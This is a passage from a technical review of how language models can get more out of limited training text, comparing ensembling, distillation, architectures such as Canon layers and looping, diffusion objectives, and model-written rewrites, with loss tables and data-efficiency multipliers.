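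*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* estimates that, for infinitely large models trained on 200 to 400 million tokens, MIR helps as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text. The measured gains are smaller. Judging by the slope of the SoftQ curve, an improvement of 0.03 at 100 million tokens is equivalent to roughly 10 percent more text. The benchmark results add little evidence. The largest gain was 10 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model without MIR had scored 45 percent, worse than guessing.

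### Turning an ensemble back into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation avoids this by training a single new model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate about 10 billion tokens of text in total, without a prompt. They then trained a 300-million-parameter student on this text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The best mixture had nine batches of generated text for each batch of real text.

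The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without distillation. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain and needed an eighth as much compute to run. Its loss was also below the 3.43 limit for infinitely large single models. By the multiplier formula, the standard recipe would need about 2.8 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.36. The extra compute went into training, which covered 33 billion tokens, including repeats and generated text.

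A model can also be used to train another of the same size that outperforms it. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.43, using real text and text the teacher had generated. The generated text contained no information from outside the original dataset, so the student must have made better use of the original data. Real text was essential. In a separate test with the same number of training tokens, a student trained on an equal mixture of real and generated text reached 3.44, while one trained only on generated text reached 4.07, much worse than the teacher.

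One explanation is that the student acts like an ensemble of two models, because it starts from different random parameters, learns some patterns of its own from the real text and picks up others from the teacher. This is probably only part of the answer, since the ensemble formula gives a loss of about 3.49 for two such models, which is higher than the student's. Generated text may also act as a regularizer by giving the model new text between repeats of the real text. The best weight decay for the students was back at the ordinary value of 0.1, which fits that idea.

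### Hundreds of passes

The Slowrun contest shows how much these methods can improve a model trained on a tiny dataset. The starting model cost about $12 to train and had a loss of 3.402. In the track without a tight compute limit, participants reduced this to 3.126 between February 26 and March 7, 2026. According to Q Labs, averaging eight copies of the starting model reduced the loss by 0.138, half of the total improvement. Changes to the architecture reduced it by 0.079, training each model 50% longer by 0.019, and training each new model partly on the previous one's predictions by 0.040.

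Mandal and colleagues, most of them at Q Labs, developed the last of these ideas further in q0. Training every ensemble member from scratch uses a lot of compute, so q0 takes many members from the same run. Every two epochs, the learning rate falls from high to low, and the program saves a copy of the model. The learning rate then jumps back up, which pushes the model towards a different solution.

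After the first eight copies, each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predictions. The program then sets each copy's weight by testing combinations on about 132,000 tokens kept out of training. The main experiment used two runs of 128 epochs each and produced 128 copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

q0 matched the loss of eight independently trained models after about 56 epochs in total, compared with the 256 they had used. After all 256 epochs, q0 had a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for the eight models. Learning from the previous copy accounted for over half of this difference, since q0 without it had a loss of 3.028. The longest experiment made 960 passes over 100 million tokens of text, for a total of 96 billion training tokens, and reached a loss of 2.987.

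The multipliers in that work are much larger than those of Kim and colleagues, mostly because the baseline is weaker. The baseline is a curve for nanochat models, which had a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens. The multipliers below for ordinary training come from comparing its losses with the same curve.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Multiplier over nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one ordinary pass | 3.802 | 2.3 |
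| One model, four ordinary passes | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A single model trained for four passes, without ensembling or distillation, already scores 4.0. Relative to that model, the longest q0 experiment has a multiplier of only about 3.2. This is close to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured for five models, but the comparison is loose because the architectures, datasets and baselines all differ.

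Ensembling also helps only with enough compute. When Mandal and colleagues divided four epochs among four models, the ensemble had a loss of 3.687, much worse than the 3.365 of a single model trained for all four. Each member had learned too little for averaging to make up the difference. Even a few passes over a corpus of trillions of tokens take so much compute that a developer may never reach the point where training a second model is the better use of it.

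### Further training on mathematics

The largest multiplier that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5, comes from a different setting. They took Llama 3.2 3B, a finished 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained it further on about 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text. The figures below are average scores on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Average score (percent) |
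|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, four passes | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4 |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble of four models beat the model trained on a single pass over the whole collection of 73 billion tokens. Its members together made 16 passes over 4 billion tokens, or 64 billion in total, so the ensemble also took slightly less compute to train.

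However, the comparison favours the ensemble because the model trained on the full collection used batches eight times larger than the others. A batch is the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. Smaller batches alone closed almost half of the gap between 4 billion and 73 billion tokens. They would probably have helped the larger run too, which would make the true multiplier lower than 17.5. Strong weight decay, the most important change in training from scratch, did not help here.

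The model had also been pretrained on a far larger body of general text. The result therefore suggests that developers can get much more out of specialist text than they usually do, but the saving does not extend to the general text needed to train a new model.

For this kind of further training, developers can avoid running several models. Averaging the parameters of eight trained models, instead of their predictions, produced one model that scored 41.3, slightly better than the ensemble. This probably works because all eight started from the same finished model and stayed close to it. When Kim and colleagues averaged the parameters of models trained from scratch, the resulting model did little better than guessing.

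## Do better architectures need fewer tokens?

A model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns text into a prediction, also affects how much training text it needs. Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

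A better architecture can need less training text because it builds in something the model would otherwise have to learn. For example, the meaning of a word often depends on the word just before it. A standard transformer has to learn from examples how to pass that information along, while a model with a direct connection between neighbouring tokens has less to learn. An architecture can also use the same parameters several times on each token, so the model does more processing without gaining parameters that could memorize the text.

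Many new architectures reduce the computation a model needs but not the text. To find out whether one needs less text, researchers have to train it and a well-tuned standard model on the same tokens and compare the results. In a large test of this kind, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the new architecture needed about 30 percent fewer tokens to match the standard model.

### Canon layers

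That test was of Canon layers, which give each token direct access to the three tokens before it:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)

Here h(t) is the list of numbers for token t, and the model learns a separate set of weights w for each number in the list. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) puts these layers at four points in every transformer layer. They increase the parameter count by at most 0.15 percent and the training time by 2 to 3 percent.

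Allen-Zhu trained transformers with Canon layers at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of filtered and partly machine-rewritten web text, and the smallest also on 2 trillion. Each model had a counterpart without Canon layers that trained on the same text in the same order. The Canon model had the higher average score over 13 benchmarks in all eight pairs. At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the MMLU score from 60.6 to 62.4 percent.

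To convert this into tokens, Allen-Zhu tracked MMLU scores during training and found when the Canon model first reached its twin's final score. In the 1-trillion-token runs, it did so with 28 percent fewer tokens at 8 billion parameters, 32 percent fewer at 3 billion and 25 percent fewer at 1.3 billion. A saving of 28 percent is a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.28), or about 1.4.

Allen-Zhu chose MMLU because the loss averages over the whole corpus and doesn't measure any particular skill. But MMLU scores are noisy. They moved by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints, more than the final difference of 1.8 points, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

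The method may also underestimate the saving. At 1.3 billion parameters, the Canon model trained on 1 trillion tokens scored 47.0 on MMLU, while the ordinary model trained on 2 trillion scored 45.5. That implies a multiplier above 2, although the longer runs used different batch sizes and learning rates. One likely reason is that such a small model gains little from a second trillion tokens. Another is that models usually improve quickly near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, and a mid-run checkpoint lacks that improvement.

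The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, which gives a transformer the order of the tokens, so the test measured the combined effect of both changes. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the differences between runs with different random seeds. It became clear only with more tokens and better text.

### Using the same layers several times

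A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times. Looping four times takes about as much compute as having four times as many layers, but adds no parameters. A looped model could therefore use more compute on scarce text before overfitting.

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained for ten epochs on 100 million tokens. Looping didn't help with little compute, but with the most compute, the best number of loops was about seven, and the loss was 0.11 lower than without looping. Judging by the slope of the SoftQ curve from the previous section, that reduction is worth roughly a third more text.

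Part of that gain probably only makes up for weak regularization, because the comparison used a fixed weight decay. When the researchers retuned weight decay for each model size, the best loss without looping was 3.40. Looped models reached the same loss with 2.2 times less compute, but the saving in text is probably less than a third.

The benefit of looping came from sharing parameters, not from the extra depth. A model with separate layers for each pass did no better than one without loops. The best weight decay also rose with the number of stored parameters but hardly changed with the number of loops.

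Sharing parameters is a disadvantage when fresh text is plentiful. Chen and colleagues found that models with separate layers reached the same loss with less compute in that setting. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that all run 20 layers deep, but those that loop more store fewer parameters. A model with eight loops has about 31 percent of the parameters of a standard model of the same width. At equal compute, more looping makes the loss worse.

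The measured benefit of looping a model's layers can depend on the baseline. *Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 100 million words using BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. A 12-layer model looped four times scored 76.2 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for a standard 48-layer model that takes as much compute to run. A standard 12-layer model scored 75.2 percent, and the one-point difference between it and the looped model was not statistically significant.

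The 48-layer model had a much lower training loss than the 12-layer one, so it most likely overfitted. It trained for ten passes with a weight decay of 0.1, and Kim and colleagues found that larger models need much stronger weight decay. Most of the five-point advantage probably comes from poor regularization of the deeper model.

### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models store many parameters but use few of them for each token, which is the opposite of looping. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared them with dense models that use the same number of parameters per token, from 80 million to 1 billion. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how often the text repeated. The mixture-of-experts models had a lower loss up to 16 passes over the text, but by 32 passes the dense models had the lower loss.

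Models with more total parameters overfitted more. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters more than a mixture-of-experts model with 158 million in total, but less than one with 244 million, although both mixture-of-experts models used only 80 million per token. Jha and colleagues also found that the assignment of tokens to sub-networks settles early in training. Each sub-network may therefore keep seeing the same small share of the text, which would make memorization easier.

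Strong dropout kept the mixture-of-experts models ahead even at 64 passes, though no method made repeated text as good as fresh text. Weight decay had little effect, but the highest value tested was 0.4, well below the best values Kim and colleagues found for dense models.

Sparse models are therefore more data-efficient than dense models with the same compute per token, if training uses a moderate number of passes over the text or strong dropout. They are probably less data-efficient than dense models with the same total number of parameters. Tian and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model needed almost three times as many parameters as a dense model to match it on the same text. A developer who is short of text but not of compute would do better with a large dense model.

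Another kind of sparsity sets individual parameters to zero. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this throughout training in *When Data Is Scarce*, repeatedly removing the smallest parameters and activating others at random. They trained 500 models on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs and fitted a version of the 2023 law for repeated text. With half the parameters at zero, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9.

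By that formula, eight passes over a dataset are worth as much as fresh text 5.4 times its size, instead of 4.5 times, a gain of 20 percent. With unlimited passes, the gain approaches 46 percent. But the formula can't account for the harm from overfitting, and the researchers used consistent settings rather than the best ones for each model. Better regularization of the dense models might remove some of the difference.

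### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train the best model on a small amount of text. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the main track allows 100 million words and a smaller track allows 10 million. Each score below is an average across several tests, including BLiMP and the language-understanding tasks in GLUE. The tests changed from year to year, so only scores from the same year are comparable.

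| Round | Words | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | ELC-BERT | 74 | 60 |
| 2023 | 10 million | ELC-BERT | 66 | 50 |
| 2024 | 100 million | GPT-BERT | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| 2024 | 10 million | GPT-BERT | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| 2025 | 100 million | Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 2025 | 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |

ELC-BERT builds on LTG-BERT, a transformer with extra normalization and changes to attention and the feed-forward networks. Each layer of ELC-BERT also receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, by 74 to 71. Most of that lead came from one test of how models generalize, and Llama did better on GLUE.

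Architecture probably explains only part of ELC-BERT's success. The model made more than 450 passes over the text in the main track and more than 2,000 in the smaller one, while the baselines made 20. Contextualizer, which won a third track that allowed data other than text, joined pieces of text in 40 different combinations, which worked better than 40 passes over the same examples.

GPT-BERT kept most of this architecture but trained on two tasks, predicting the next token and filling in hidden ones. Its 11-point lead over the best baseline in the main track overstates the improvement, because the organizers had trouble training that baseline, LTG-BERT. LTG-BERT scored only 69 on BLiMP, while ELC-BERT, which has nearly the same architecture, had scored 85 the year before. GPT-BERT scored 86.

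Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, estimated how different types of changes related to scores across that year's entries. New architectures were associated with scores 3.5 points higher, new training objectives with 4.5 points and custom datasets with 4.8. Ordering the text, for example from easy to hard, was the most popular approach in both years of the challenge, but was associated with scores 3.6 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. These correlations don't isolate the effect of each change, because the entries differed in many ways and those trained with more compute also scored higher.

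In 2025, the BabyLM organizers limited training to the equivalent of ten passes over the training data and retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the main track beat this baseline on language tasks. In the smaller track, AMLM-Hard-Decay won by one point with a training objective that hides the words the model finds hardest to predict.

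Separate prizes for human-like behaviour went to CLASS-IT, a model trained to follow instructions, and to MoEP, a mixture-of-experts model. BLM won a new track for learning from a teacher model, but beat the baseline by only 0.3 points on language tasks. No entry beat the baselines in the text-and-image track in 2024 or 2025.

The call for the fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), added a multilingual track. On May 6, the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

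The 2025 baselines also allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. GPT-BERT scored 57.3 on 10 million words, while GPT-2, an older standard transformer, scored 55.4 on 100 million, which implies a multiplier of more than 10. But the organizers included GPT-2 as a naive baseline, with a learning rate 140 times lower than GPT-BERT's, so tuning GPT-2 better would probably shrink the multiplier considerably. GPT-BERT also has a different training objective, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from architecture.

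### Do the gains multiply?

Multiplying the gains from Canon layers (1.4), looping (1.3) and zeroed parameters (1.2), which gives about 2.2, does not reliably estimate their combined effect. The Canon result comes from training on a trillion tokens, while the other two come from repeating small datasets and may partly reflect weak regularization of the standard models.

Gains from different methods can also overlap. Looping and weight decay both limit overfitting, and Chen and colleagues found that retuning weight decay for looped models lowered the loss by at most another 0.02.

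Allen-Zhu found a larger overlap in models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Gated linear attention adds each new token to a fading memory, while Gated DeltaNet also corrects what the memory already holds. Gated DeltaNet had the higher benchmark average at every size, by up to 1.1 points, but the difference was at most 0.3 points when both models had Canon layers. Most of Gated DeltaNet's advantage on these benchmarks apparently came from passing information between neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly.

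Better architectures and ensembling seem to work together. In the Slowrun contest, architectural changes lowered the loss on top of the gain from ensembling. The architectural part is worth roughly 20 percent more text, by the SoftQ slope, but that result comes from training on 100 million tokens. At a trillion tokens, the best-supported multiplier is the 1.4 from Canon layers alone, and it is unclear how much of that would remain with ensembling or many passes over the same text.

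## Can other objectives or model-generated rewrites extract more from a corpus?

An ordinary language model learns by next-token prediction, so a passage of 1,000 tokens gives it about 1,000 predictions to learn from. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" trains it to predict "Canberra" from "Australia" but not "Australia" from "Canberra". One pass over a text may therefore leave much of its information unlearned. Chai and Xiong's finding that a second pass helps nearly as much as fresh text also suggests this.

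When a model trains on the same text again, it repeats the same predictions and can easily memorize the answers. Developers can avoid this by using a training objective that turns one passage into many prediction problems, or by having a language model rewrite the passage in new words or add reasoning that its author left out. Diffusion language models, the best-known alternative to next-token prediction, beat next-token models in several experiments with heavily repeated text, but most of that advantage disappeared once the next-token models had stronger regularization. Rewriting has produced data-efficiency multipliers of 1.5 to 1.8, but with help from a model that had learned from far more text.

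### Filling in blanks

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in missing words. Training on a passage has four steps:

1. The training program picks a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a blank symbol with probability r.
3. The model predicts all the missing tokens at once, using the visible tokens on both sides.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely.

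With r at 40 percent, the model might see "The ___ froze in ___" and have to predict "river" and "January". The next pass blanks out different words. A five-word sentence has 32 masked versions and a passage of L tokens has 2^L, so the model almost never sees the same version twice. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several steps.

The loss for a masked passage is

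(1/r) × sum over missing tokens of −log p(token given the visible tokens)

Dividing by r keeps lightly masked passages, which have few blanks, from counting for less.

Training with this objective takes a lot of compute. On average, half the tokens are blank, so each pass gives about half as many predictions as ordinary training. The model also has to learn to fill in text in many orders instead of specializing in one. Earlier studies found that masked diffusion needed up to 16 times as much compute as next-token prediction to reach the same loss. However, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that those studies used each token only once and increased the text along with the compute. They therefore could not show whether diffusion needs more computation or more text.

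### When diffusion overtakes next-token prediction

To separate the two, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25, 50 and 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. In single-epoch training at the compute-optimal size, diffusion was far behind, with a loss of 10.65 compared with 7.07. With repeated training on 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500, and the researchers saw no sign of overfitting. Judging by the slope of the SoftQ curve, that difference of 0.16 is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much text.

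They also fitted the 2023 law for repeated text. The constant R*, which controls how quickly repeats lose their value, was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. R* compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model, and a diffusion model learns less than an ordinary one from the first pass, so these figures do not mean that diffusion gets 16 times as much out of the same text.

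The crossover point is the amount of compute at which diffusion catches up. For U unique tokens, the fitted formula is approximately

C ≈ 190 × U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, the formula puts the crossover point at 4.7 × 10^19 operations, and each doubling of the text multiplies that by 4.5. For 10 trillion tokens, it gives 3.5 × 10^30 operations, over 100,000 times what an ordinary compute-optimal model would need for a single pass over the same text. That extrapolation is very rough, but it suggests that using diffusion to extract more from a corpus the size of the public web would take an extremely large amount of compute.

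*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger saving. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion total tokens, varying how many were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well on benchmarks as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion, a multiplier of about 3. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended, so the researchers put the true figure above 3.

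The crossover came later with more unique text or higher-quality text, and earlier with larger models. With much more than 1.5 billion unique tokens, it did not happen within the 96 billion training tokens. In a longer test on code, two models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python. On some programming benchmarks, the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one early in training, but on HumanEval, another such benchmark, it did so only near the end.

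The most extreme run made 480 passes over 1 billion tokens. The diffusion model scored 56 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, and 33 percent on MMLU. The ordinary model scored 41 and 29 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent on both tests, so the HellaSwag result is much more impressive than the MMLU one.

Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an ordinary model to reach its best performance. Generating text also takes 16 to 4,700 times as many operations, depending on the length of the text, although much of this work can run in parallel. Diffusion models also overfit eventually. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, the loss started to rise sooner for larger models and smaller datasets, as it does for ordinary models.

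### Were the ordinary models poorly regularized?

Random blanks are a form of noise, which makes memorization harder. Both 2025 papers tested whether adding noise or regularization would let ordinary models catch up with diffusion models, and concluded that it would not. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some of the input tokens and applied dropout to attention, and neither lowered the loss. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10 percent of the input helped, as did dropout, but diffusion still did better.

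In an October 2025 reply, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8 |
| Next-token prediction with masked inputs | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
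| Next-token prediction, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Next-token prediction, 10 percent dropout in feed-forward networks | 51.3 |

Masking the inputs gave an ordinary model over 90 percent of diffusion's gain, and weight decay and dropout both did better than diffusion. Dropout's effect depended on where it was applied. In attention, it stopped the loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores, which may partly explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no benefit.

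The comparison isn't entirely fair to diffusion, because its loss was still falling when training stopped. Ni and colleagues also tested noise with a larger model and a third as much unique text, and diffusion has a bigger advantage under those conditions.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. These are the losses on 100 million unique tokens:

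| Parameters | Ordinary, usual weight decay | Diffusion, usual weight decay | Ordinary, strong weight decay | Diffusion, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, diffusion models easily outperform ordinary ones, as in the earlier experiments. With strong weight decay, both kinds of model improve, and the ordinary models are slightly ahead at all three sizes. The ordinary models trained for only 16 or 32 epochs, compared with up to 500 or 800 for the diffusion models.

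A small difference in loss between an ordinary model and a diffusion model is hard to interpret. The ordinary model's loss measures exactly how much probability it assigns to the text, while the diffusion model's loss is an upper limit, because it averages over many orders of filling in the blanks, so the true figure may be lower. Models can also rank differently on benchmarks than on loss. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) compared models with 1.7 billion parameters and found that one type of diffusion model beat an ordinary model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, despite predicting text less well.

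Compared with a well-regularized ordinary model, diffusion has a data-efficiency multiplier of about 1 on 100 million tokens and needs 25 to 30 times as many passes. It could still come out ahead in larger models. The difference in loss shrank from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grew, and weight decay was tuned only for the ordinary models.

### More varied tasks for ordinary models

An ordinary model can be trained with some of the variety of diffusion training. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a model with 278 million parameters to predict tokens in several fixed orders, such as left to right and random permutations. Each additional order delayed overfitting, and with 16 orders the loss after 100 epochs was close to that of diffusion. Training GPT-BERT, the BabyLM winner, on two tasks is a similar compromise.

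Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens and always tested it on ordinary next-token prediction.

| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15 percent of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
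| Replace 15 percent with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a later token | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5 percent, read backwards and predict later tokens | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement works better than blanks, probably because the model has to identify which words are wrong. The changes can also interfere with one another. Replacing 15 percent of the tokens while predicting later ones gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than no change. The researchers think wrong words nearby make a distant token almost impossible to predict.

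Predicting later tokens is closely related to multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several upcoming tokens at every position. In this experiment, the model predicted only one token at each position, between one and five places ahead, and the distance varied from passage to passage. About 64 percent of passages used the ordinary next token. When all five distances were equally common, the benefit disappeared and the lowest loss was 4.016. The experiment used only one model size, so it does not show whether larger models gain more from predicting further ahead.

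These gains probably overlap heavily with those from stronger weight decay, which was set to only 0.033 here, a third of the usual value. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, strong weight decay and retuning lowered the loss of a model of almost the same size by 0.47, more than twice the largest reduction in the table. Adding masked-input regularization lowered it by only another 0.003, although larger models gained more.

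Diffusion models can also use random words in place of blanks. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind with up to 10 billion parameters. For a given compute budget, the best of these models had more parameters and trained on fewer tokens than the best model trained with blanks, and reached a similar loss. The method trades parameters for text, so it saves text only for a developer who can afford to train and run a larger model.

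### Having a model rewrite the corpus

Rephrasing a document presents the same content in different words, so a model gains less from memorizing the exact wording. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 164,000 web documents totaling 200 million tokens. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. At 32 versions per document, the rewrites total about 3.7 billion tokens.

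The researchers then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. For each number of rewrites, they tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of passes over the originals and the share of generated text. They measured the loss on ordinary web pages, so learning to imitate Wikipedia would not by itself have lowered it.

The best loss was 3.55 without rewrites and 3.41 with 32 rewrites per document, a data-efficiency multiplier of 1.48. By that point the improvement had nearly levelled off. The baseline already used strong weight decay and repeated passes, so the gain from rewrites is in addition to theirs. The conversion from loss to text is fairly safe, because the equivalent amounts of text are well within the range of dataset sizes the group tested in 2025.

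In that experiment, the rewrites were separate documents in random order. Kim and colleagues also tried two ways of combining all the text generated from one document into a single long "megadoc".

The first method, stitching, joins all the rewrites of a document and puts the original at the end. This order worked slightly better than putting the original first. The researchers suspect that a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed original from looser rewrites than from the reverse. Most megadocs are far longer than the 4,096 tokens the model can read at once, but it still often sees several versions of the same content together.

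The second method adds reasoning that the text leaves out. For example, a report might say that a riverbed is soft and that engineers chose deep foundations for a bridge, but not explain the connection. The program cuts each document into equal pieces, and at each cut Llama reads the text on both sides and writes the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from one to the other. The new model trains on the original text with these "latent thoughts" inserted.

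| Training text, 32 generated passages per document | Data-efficiency multiplier | Improvement on three benchmarks (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1 | None |
| Separate rewrites | 1.48 | 5 |
| Stitched rewrites | 1.64 | 6 |
| Originals with latent thoughts | 1.80 | 9 |

Megadocs helped even on web pages shorter than about 600 tokens, so the gain isn't limited to long documents. Much of their advantage over separate rewrites came from longer training. Megadocs did best with 32 passes over the originals and nine generated tokens for every original token, or about 64 billion training tokens in total. Separate rewrites did best with a fifth as much training. Megadocs still did better at those shorter settings, but their lead no longer grew with the number of generated passages. The longer settings were the highest tested, so even more training might have helped.

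The idea of latent thoughts comes from *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan et al., 2025). According to Kim and colleagues, that work did not find a lower loss on mathematical web text. The results may differ because Ruan and colleagues used smaller chunks, while Llama was given the whole document at every cut in the megadoc experiment. The researchers did not test how much this mattered.

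### When does rewriting count as data efficiency?

Rewriting improves data efficiency if the rewriter learned only from the corpus it rewrites. Otherwise, the rewrites can contain facts and patterns from other text, which the new model then learns indirectly. A fair data-efficiency multiplier therefore has to include the rewriter's training data.

By this test, the megadoc multipliers do not measure data efficiency. The baseline would need about 360 million tokens to match the best megadoc result, but Llama had learned from far more. Latent thoughts are the most doubtful case, because Llama was explicitly told to supply missing background knowledge. Self-distillation, in which a model trains on text from an earlier model of the same kind, passes the test if the earlier model saw only the same corpus.

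Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think the gains do not come only from outside knowledge. One is that the benefit of every rewriting method grew when they increased the new model from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters, even though this narrowed the gap in ability between it and Llama. This is weak evidence, since a larger model can also absorb more outside knowledge from Llama.

Ensembling gives similarly mixed evidence. An ensemble of unlimited size had an estimated loss of 3.31 when trained on the original text alone. The rewriting methods lowered that by at least 0.12, while self-distillation did not lower it. Rewriting therefore provides a gain that averaging several models does not, but that gain could come from new information supplied by Llama.

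A rewriter that passes the test cannot add facts missing from the corpus, but it can make existing information easier to learn, for example by stating a fact in several ways or spelling out a step in an argument.

Kim and colleagues describe two other studies that come closer to passing. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns how related documents in its corpus are connected and uses this to generate new ones. Training on these documents improved a model without adding original data. In the other study, by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote articles for its own further training. Training repeatedly on the original articles, which contain only 1.3 million tokens, improved its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5 percent, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites improved it by 16.6 percent.

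That result passes the test only if the corpus includes Llama's earlier training data as well as the articles, because the method relied on what Llama had learned from that data but used no other model. The gain is in answering questions about a few articles, so it doesn't give a multiplier for general text.

The same experiments show why a small test of general pretraining is difficult. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama produced rewrites that were useless or harmful. A model trained from scratch on 200 million tokens would be much worse at following instructions, so Kim and colleagues had to use an outside rewriter. Very large rewriters seem unnecessary, however, since going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters brought little further benefit. The paper cites several other studies with similar results, including *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025), which studied generated text for training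 on trillions of tokens. *BeyondWeb* also used an outside rewriter, so its gains do not pass the test either.

If a developer trained on the whole public web, any rewriter trained on public text would have learned from the same corpus, apart from the comparatively small amount of private data used to teach it to follow instructions. Rewriting would then count as data efficiency, but the multiplier of 1.8 would not apply, because the training text would already contain most of the outside knowledge that may have contributed to that figure.

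## Does the order of the training data matter?

Developers usually shuffle their training text, so children's stories, legal contracts and computer code appear in random order. Curriculum learning replaces the shuffle with a planned order, traditionally from easy to hard. Researchers also use the term for other orders, such as low-quality text first and high-quality text last. Unlike filtering, ordering discards no text, and it needs little extra compute, so even a small gain would be worthwhile.

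Ordering text from easy to hard often helps early in training, but most of the benefit usually disappears by the end. Keeping the best text for last can help if the model is still making large updates when it reaches that text. The largest savings, up to a factor of 4.8, apply only to small specialist collections that a developer mixes with plentiful ordinary text.

### What makes a text easy?

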